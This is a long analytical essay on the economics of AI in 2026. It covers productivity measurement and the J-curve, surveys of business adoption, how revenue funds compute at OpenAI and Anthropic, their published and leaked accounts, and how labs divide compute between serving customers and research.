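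Suppose a hospital could spend $8 million reorganising its records so that a model could work with them, and would gain $12 million. If the supplier's prices take half the gain, the hospital keeps $6 million, which is less than it would spend, so it does not go ahead, even though the project would have left the two $4 million better off overall. The supplier then sees few hospitals that could use a better medical model and has less reason to build one. The hospital's payments would also have helped finance models that banks and law firms use, but it would get nothing for that. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought that a large, predictable buyer could break the deadlock, as the American military and space programmes had done for early semiconductors.

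The theory explains why users need to invest. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in 2021 why the investment makes the statistics look bad at first. Economists calculate productivity growth as what remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of inputs:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Statisticians count the hours that employees spend redesigning a process as labour, but mostly do not count the redesigned process as output. Take a company whose 100 employees produce $10 million of sales a year. If ten of them spend a year on redesign, sales fall to $9 million and measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, even though the new process is valuable. The next year all 100 return to ordinary work, use the new process and sell $11.5 million, a jump of 28 percent. Part of that jump is a return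 on the earlier investment, but because the investment was never recorded, the whole jump is counted as productivity growth. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, a pattern that three economists called the productivity J-curve. They estimated the value of such hidden assets from share prices, since investors pay for a company's methods as well as its buildings. By their estimate, counting the assets that went with computers and software would have put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

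The J-curve is a risky argument during the dip, because a technology that never pays off starts the same way. The argument would be stronger if companies that have redesigned their work pulled ahead. In McKinsey's survey, 6 percent of respondents attributed at least 5 percent of their organisation's operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. That fits the theory, but the group has only 92 members, and a company that is doing well can more easily afford a redesign. The group was also no larger than in 2025.

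So far, the initial dip in productivity has been easier to find than the later gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman Sachs research that found no link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but a productivity gain of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

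A rough calculation shows that those findings are compatible. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. If it made those hours 30 percent more productive, the gain over the week would be 1.1 percent, close to what they expect for their firms. This is only a guide to the size of the effect, because other staff may use AI more or less than executives do.

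### What the adoption surveys count

Estimates of the share of businesses or workers using AI at the end of 2026 range from a quarter to nine-tenths. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the lowest figure on 4 December, from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Gallup surveys employees and publishes its latest results in *Artificial Intelligence*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payments data instead of survey answers.

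| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg | US businesses of every size | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
| Gallup, August | US employees | Use in the person's own job | 16% daily, 32% a few times a week or more, 53% a few times a year or more |
| St. Louis Fed, September | US businesses in payments data | Paying for an AI product or service | More than half |
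| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June | People in organisations of all sizes | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

Company size explains much of the gap. The Census Bureau counts a restaurant with four employees and a bank with 40,000 as one business each, and America has far more small restaurants than large banks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October, AI use was 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 percent among those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special Census supplement from last winter, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1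 billion in revenue, where a respondent can truthfully answer yes if a single department uses AI.

People also use AI without their employer's involvement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys and finds that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work at the end of 2025, while about 18 percent of firms used AI. Gallup counts an employee who drafts a letter with a chatbot twice a year as a user, but the manager who answers the Census Bureau's questions may not know about it.

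The Census Bureau's wording also caused confusion. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and an accountant using a chatbot for correspondence might reasonably answer no. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* took the results of that question, an estimated 11 percent of workers, as a sign that demand had gone flat. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the rate on that question has risen throughout. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compares only answers to the new question and shows an increase from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, so the rise has been speeding up.

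Firms' plans have predicted their later use of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual use had reached that level (Federal Reserve, 2026). Current use is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months ago, and 28.2 percent expect to be using AI by the middle of 2027.

The headline adoption rates don't measure how much work AI does. In the Census supplement, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer functions. Among employees whose organisations have introduced AI, 65 percent told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In McKinsey's survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, while 37 percent saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about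 the same share as a year earlier.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread like electricity or the internet, which were transformative but took decades to change the economy. In a talk of the same name, based on the same work, Narayanan separates this process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters find uses for it, and finally people and institutions adapt to it.

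Each stage has its own speed, and the essay argues that better models accelerate only the first. A high score on a professional exam is weak evidence that a product will be useful at work, because exams leave out the parts of a job that are hard to test. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, users need evidence of safety that developers can gather only by expanding use gradually. Organisations also change their rules, training and lines of responsibility only as fast as people can adapt. The essay cites an estimate that generative AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of American working hours in 2024, a small share given how many people had tried it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of the thesis, extends the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

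Spending in 2026 challenges the view that businesses adopt new technology slowly. Google's cloud business grew by 63 percent in the year to the first quarter and Amazon's by 28 percent, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). Goldman Sachs estimates that companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI-related capital projects this year. AI developers' sales have also multiplied. More than half the businesses in the St. Louis Fed's data were paying for AI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas American factories took about four decades from the first power stations to run half of their machinery on electricity.

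Suppliers, however, are spending capital before they know whether customers will come, and some of the cloud companies' growth comes from renting computing capacity to AI developers. Organisations also find it easier to buy AI than to change what they produce with it. The surveys suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about how quickly organisations would pay for AI, if they are read as forecasting slow sales, but have so far been right about how slowly it would change what those organisations produce. Another year or two of data could change the verdict on output, since the J-curve would produce the same pattern shortly before a rise.

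Some customers would use more AI if their budgets allowed it. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The most successful users reported this limit with coding agents about three times as often as the rest. If models were cheaper, customers limited by cost would use them more almost immediately, without changing their habits.

Agents may also weaken the calculation from working hours, which assumes that AI works only while a person is using it. An agent that runs overnight adds output without adding to anyone's hours of use. AI can also do some of the complementary work that delayed earlier technologies. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. A company that can write the code connecting its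 old database to a new model in an afternoon has a shorter dip to get through. But software is only part of the job, and Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the survey, writes that "the limiting factor is increasingly the organization's ability to absorb change".

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and that their account of how people and AI will divide the work does not cover it. Readers who expect systems far more capable than people will therefore find the slow timetable less convincing, since such systems might do the adapting themselves. *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers can build AGI inside the laboratory. If a model has to learn a doctor's or a manager's job from real practice, slow adoption by hospitals and offices will slow the research too. If developers can get most of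 the way with simulated tasks and automatic marking, slow adoption will mainly reduce their income.

Some evidence already suggests that new capabilities are easier to adopt inside the laboratory that develops them. When the developer is its own customer, as with AlphaEvolve, it doesn't have to negotiate a contract or convince a regulator, and the engineers who know the system can write the evaluator. Google used the matrix multiplication step that AlphaEvolve improved to train Gemini, the family of models on which AlphaEvolve runs.

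## How sales and investment pay for larger models

Developers care how fast customers adopt their products because each generation of models has taken more compute than the last, and sales help pay for it. OpenAI (2026) describes this process as a flywheel. More compute produces more capable models, which make better products. Those products bring in more users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. This reinvestment is the main way selling pre-AGI technology could bring AGI closer. OpenAI described the flywheel while announcing that investors had committed another $122 billion, so its sales were evidently not yet paying for its compute on their own.

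### The evidence for each link

More compute produces better models, but with steeply diminishing returns. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from test scores, tripling a model's training compute adds about 0.18, and tripling it again adds the same amount at three times the cost. A year of improvements in methods adds more than one tripling does. Those improvements also depend on compute, because researchers need it for their experiments.

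Better models have brought in customers in bursts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, tracks run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 then took its run rate to $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. But products also spread after their release, and You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving.

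More users do not always mean much more revenue. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, only 8.5 percent of the people who use it each week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest cost money to serve, though OpenAI has begun to show advertisements. According to The Financial Express (2026), Anthropic earned 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by the amount they use, so its revenue rises when those customers use Claude for more work.

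Developers also need time to turn revenue into compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent sales to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, but even this will not buy enough compute to meet demand. Much of what a developer earns this year will therefore pay for compute that arrives in 2027 or later.

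Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, compares the company's compute with its revenue in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. The steady ratio does not prove that compute caused the revenue, because any two quantities that triple every year keep a steady ratio, and OpenAI ordered much of the compute because it expected the sales. Friar believes that more compute would have brought faster growth, but she was also making the case for buying more.

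Anthropic spent a smaller share of what it earned on compute than OpenAI expected to. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $17 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI earned $10 billion that quarter. Its president, Greg Brockman, expected it to spend $50 billion on compute that year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

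### What the accounts show

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its share sale. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI has not published equivalent accounts. The technology writer Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's audited figures for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), using leaked documents that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from press reports of a presentation to investors.

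The last column of the table divides revenue by operating costs, which include research.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $1.26 billion | 96% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | 30% |
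| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | 48% |

Both companies' net losses are far larger, but they are a poor guide to sales. Anthropic lost $104.04 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $94.32 billion came from a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments that investors can turn into shares. These gain value when the company does, and accounting rules count the gain as a loss for the company. Boran explains in *Anthropic’s guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much* that the charge stops once the notes become shares. OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025 reflects a similar charge of $41.55 billion.

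The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $80, though each is left with $80. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

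How a company counts revenue can considerably change its apparent size. In October the Financial Times put OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion, while earlier reports had given $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) relays an explanation, given to CNBC by someone familiar with the matter, that the higher figure ($68 billion by CNBC's count) included partners' sales in full. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is also $68 billion. The comparison favors OpenAI because its figure is for the end of the quarter rather than the quarter's average, but much of the gap between the two companies may be due to accounting.

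Combining OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales removes the effect of one company overtaking the other. You and Bye found that the companies' combined revenue run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and then at 7.5-fold a year until August 2026, when it reached $105 billion. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute has grown more slowly, at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute, more than $10 for every dollar of sales, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending less than 60 cents per dollar of sales.

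### How strongly revenue responds to compute

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure. A year later it earned $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion. Revenue had risen 14-fold and the compute bill 3.8-fold. Suppose that revenue R depends on compute K as

R = A · K^ε

where A stands for everything else that affects sales, such as the quality of the models, and ε is the elasticity, a measure of how strongly revenue responds to compute. If A had stayed the same, then

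ε = ln(14.0) / ln(3.84) ≈ 2

and doubling the compute would have multiplied revenue by about four.

If a company spends a fixed share s of each year's revenue on the next year's compute, next year's compute is s · A · K^ε. When ε is 1, compute grows by the same factor every year. When ε is less than 1, growth fades and compute settles at a fixed level unless better models keep raising A. When ε is more than 1, growth gets faster every year once the company is past a certain size. An elasticity of 2 cannot last, because four triplings of compute would take Anthropic's revenue from $68 billion a year to more than $400 trillion, and world output last year was $118 trillion.

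Other comparisons give quite different answers:

| Comparison | Revenue | Compute | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 14-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.0 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026 | 13-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | up 47% | up about 80% | 0.7 |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025, compute in gigawatts | 10-fold | 9.5-fold | 1.0 |

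The figure of 0.7 probably understates the response, because it comes from a quarter in which Anthropic paid high prices for compute at short notice. The figure of 2 probably overstates it, for three reasons. First, A changed, since Anthropic released much better models and made them cheaper to run. Second, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it could sell new capacity without cutting prices, whereas a company with idle chips would have had to find new buyers. Third, Anthropic had ordered most of the new compute long before demand surged, so its compute bill could not rise along with its sales.

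Some of Anthropic's growth also came from taking sales from OpenAI, and the industry as a whole cannot grow that way. Suppose two companies have equal compute and sell $10 billion each. One doubles its compute and takes half of the other's sales, while the whole market grows from $20 billion to $30 billion. The winner's revenue rises to $25 billion, which gives an elasticity of revenue to compute of 1.3. For the industry, compute and revenue have both risen by half, an elasticity of 1. An estimate from one company that was short of supply and overtaking its rival therefore cannot establish how revenue grows with compute across the industry, or even at that company the following year.

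### Money earned and money raised

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 left nothing for research. The company took in $13.07 billion and spent $1.73 billion more than that on serving customers ($7.5 billion), sales and marketing ($5.73 billion) and administration ($1.57 billion). Research and development cost another $19.18 billion, and investors in effect paid for all of it on the promise of future sales.

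Revenue from customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's spending in 2026. In the first half of the year, the company took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving customers. Most of the remaining compute went to research and internal use. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding. The unspent money still helps Anthropic, because a supplier is more willing to sign a ten-year contract with a customer that has $131 billion in the bank.

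Anthropic then raised much more. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, a price that valued it at around $1.5 trillion, and expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately. The public shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the offer price, buyers paid about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. They were paying for growth, but not necessarily for AGI, since selling several hundred billion dollars' worth of coding and office tools a year might justify the price. No public figures show how much of the price reflects hopes for AGI.

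OpenAI will depend on investors for longer. It projects that revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 and that it will spend $278 billion more than it takes in over those years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) also reports a forecast cash burn of $40 billion for 2027. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would cover both years and leave $37 billion toward the other $193 billion, so OpenAI could still need new money even if its sales grow as planned.

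Lenders have also provided money before the sales arrived. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres. For the chips, a company that exists only for this deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion with that promise and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without it. Part of the difference is due to the unprotected lenders also being last in line for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit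 on compute.

### Models in which automation attracts investment

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, modeled this loop up to full automation in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He measures progress in effective compute, which is the compute used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In his model, as effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Once investors notice, they spend faster on compute and research. AI also begins to do some of the research on chips and methods, which raises effective compute further. Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would require about 10,000 times more effective compute, and his median estimate of the time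 needed was roughly three years.

Current growth rates give a similar answer. If spending on compute grows three- to fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, effective compute grows 18- to 24-fold a year and passes 10,000 times its current level in about three years. This assumes that a dollar keeps buying the same amount of compute and that the largest training runs keep their share of it. If full automation needed a million-fold increase in effective compute, the same growth would provide it in four to five years. The estimate depends less on the size of the gap than on whether the growth can continue, and so on whether sales and investment keep funding it.

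Sales are still small on Davidson's scale. Cognitive work is worth very roughly $50 trillion a year worldwide, so a fifth of it is worth about $10 trillion. The market for generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year. Revenue understates how much work AI can do, since customers pay less for it than for the labour it replaces and many organisations have not adopted it yet.

In GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, an imaginary planner who knows how the technology will develop decides how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into chips, chip factories, research and ordinary capital. Larger training runs allow AI to do more tasks, which raises output and so pays for more compute. Output depends on all tasks together, so the tasks that only people can do hold back growth until machines can do them too. The planner foresees the returns and invests long before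 they arrive. With the default settings, the planner would have invested far more in 2025 than companies did. Companies may have been investing too little, or the model may omit what holds real investors back, such as doubt about whether full automation will come. Epoch AI also built a version with uncertain investors, who spend less.

In Davidson's account, investors react mostly to automation they can see, as Anthropic's investors did when its value climbed with its sales in 2026. In GATE, a planner acts on forecasts, as many of Anthropic's lenders did in early 2026, before its sales surged. Both accounts have difficulty with who gets the value. GATE's planner counts every benefit to the whole economy, but a real company recovers only what its customers pay, and competition has been cutting the price of a given capability by a large factor every year.

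### How the revenue forecasts fared

Outside forecasters greatly underestimated AI revenue. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July. Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales does not explain the error. Its fees to partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, about a sixth of its revenue, and subtracting a sixth from its run rate would still leave the combined August total at about $94 billion.

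Across all the subjects that Todd scored, AI experts came closer than superforecasters but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the spring that the company could grow 80-fold this year, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. If he meant annual revenue, that would be about $367 billion, and Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in nine months. Extending the existing trend worked well in at least one case, when Epoch AI projected in February from Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth that Anthropic could pass OpenAI by the middle of the year, which it did.

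Revenue growth may be slowing. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, then rose by 47 percent in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) considers whether demand for the company's coding tools is nearing saturation. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50 percent in the same quarter, so some of Anthropic's slowdown may be due to customers going back to OpenAI.

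### Where the loop can break

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue this year, so losing one of them would cost it about 5 percent of revenue on average. Nearly half of its revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models and could favour their own. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint (2026), these probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. Based on sales in the first nine months of the year, cutting off all the customers who broke the terms would cost Anthropic around $2 billion, but keeping them would help any competitors among them catch up.

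Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a developer can charge a premium. They have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So far the effect on revenue looks small. China's six leading AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Customers with long, difficult tasks still have reason to pay for the newest and most reliable model. But if a four-month-old model became good enough for most work, developers would have to cut prices just as their largest bills arrived.

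At the end of September, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. About $451.6 billion of that was due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the next 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion, however little capacity it uses. Its largest contract for Nvidia chips, with SpaceX's AI business, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice from early 2027. OpenAI has made similar commitments, including about $300 billion to the cloud company Oracle, according to *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

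Amodei has said that if growth turns out to be fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". A company that sells $10 billion a year and expects tenfold growth might order $60 billion of compute for the next year. If sales grew only fivefold, to $50 billion, it would be $10 billion short before paying any staff. Ordering too little is also costly. In the third quarter Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost more than capacity under long contracts and helped turn its operating profit into a loss.

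Anthropic's cash makes sudden failure unlikely. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit at the end of September, and the two share sales bring the total to about $252 billion. If sales stayed at $68 billion a year and costs other than compute at about $21 billion, Anthropic would have around $200 billion more by the end of 2030. Together with its reserves, that would just about cover the $451.6 billion in commitments due by then. But it would have spent everything its investors had given it, and would still have the other half of its commitments to pay.

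Several of the companies that sell Anthropic its compute also own part of it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or rent out computing capacity, bought the $26 billion of private shares. OpenAI has similar ties to its suppliers. When OpenAI agreed in 2025 to install Nvidia's systems, it announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as it installed them.

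Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment can return to it as sales without any outside customer paying. But the supplier's investment may cover only part of the spending. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Amazon promised to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. Even if Amazon invests the full amount, at least three-quarters of the money has to come from customers or other investors. A greater danger is that the losses would come all at once. If demand disappointed, the suppliers would lose sales, their shares in the developers would fall in value, and Broadcom and Google could have to pay on their guarantees, just when the developers most needed to borrow from the suppliers.

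## How labs divide computing power between customers and research

Serving customers competes for a developer's chips with capability research, which produces stronger models, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. Product revenue helps pay for research and future computing power, but chips that are serving customers cannot be used for experiments in the meantime.

Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The company does not disclose how it divides compute between customers and research, but it says customers have consistently wanted more than it had. It could therefore probably have sold much of the capacity it kept for research.

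### Anthropic's split

The prospectus gives Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure and its cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware divided the cost of revenue by that total and estimated the cost of free access separately.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
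| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million (5%) | $640 million (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The customers' share is an upper limit because cost of revenue can include things other than chips, such as support staff. Spending on paying customers more than doubled, but total spending grew faster. About $4.7 billion of the $6.6 billion increase went to training, research and internal use.

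Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 in the first half of 2026, up from $1.14 a year earlier, so the company could serve far more business with a smaller share of its compute. At the later rate, moving a tenth of its research and internal compute to paying customers would have added about $4 billion, or 25%, to revenue for those six months. The real gain would have been smaller, since the customers still waiting may have been less willing to pay. Even so, Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue to develop future models.

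These figures are in dollars, and Anthropic pays more for capacity it rents at short notice, so customers' share of the actual computation could be higher or lower than 27 percent. The research figure covers the training of new models, experiments, safety work and the staff's own use of Claude, including any use unrelated to research. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian report on the industry, puts the share of spending that does not serve paying customers at 73 percent, but that includes spending on free users.

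Safety research gets a small part of the total. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by Anthropic's own measurement, safety took about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. If that week was typical, and if research accounts for most of the 66 percent in the table, safety got about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute. Anthropic calls its 6 percent estimate conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

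### Estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI has not published how it divides its computing power between customers and research, but its spending gives a rough estimate. According to its leaked accounts for 2025, it spent $7.5 billion on serving customers, or 28 percent of its combined spending on serving and research. Research spending includes salaries, so customers' share of the computing power was probably higher.

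A second estimate uses OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. Of the roughly $17 billion Microsoft received, about $6 billion, or 36 percent, was for serving customers. This estimate is also flawed, because OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue and rents chips from other companies.

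Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $2 billion, or 29 percent, went to running models for users. All three estimates put that share well below half, as at Anthropic. None of them separates out spending on ChatGPT's free users.

### Why research needs more than the final training run

The training run that produces a released model is a small part of research spending. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to an OpenAI proposal for limiting the pace of development. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the count includes reinforcement learning, the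 training on checkable answers that follows pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same page, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice reaches perhaps 40 percent of that, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million. The $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months would have paid for more than 40 such runs, but Anthropic released only a handful of models. Even a run ten times larger would have used less than a quarter of the money.

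Much of the rest probably goes on experiments. Researchers test new methods on small models first, because most ideas fail and small tests use little compute. But some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test the promising ones again at a larger scale. If a team tries 300 changes at one percent of full scale and repeats the best 20 at ten percent, the first round uses three times as much compute as the final run and the second uses twice as much, so the experiments take five-sixths of the total. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes a similar filter, in which experiments have to look useful for making Claude smarter and their results inform the people who decide on the large training runs before they commit the compute. Epoch AI similarly estimates that only a minority of OpenAI's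 research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models.

Researchers also need chips to produce and filter training data, evaluate models, and run the agents that now help them. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today.

Experiments are worth the cost because better methods can improve a model even when its pretraining stays the same. Kaplan compared each model's pretraining loss with its score on a version of Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家 gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

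| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best at predicting text, yet it scored below both o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. The later training that produced these gains also takes compute, but researchers first had to discover how to do it.

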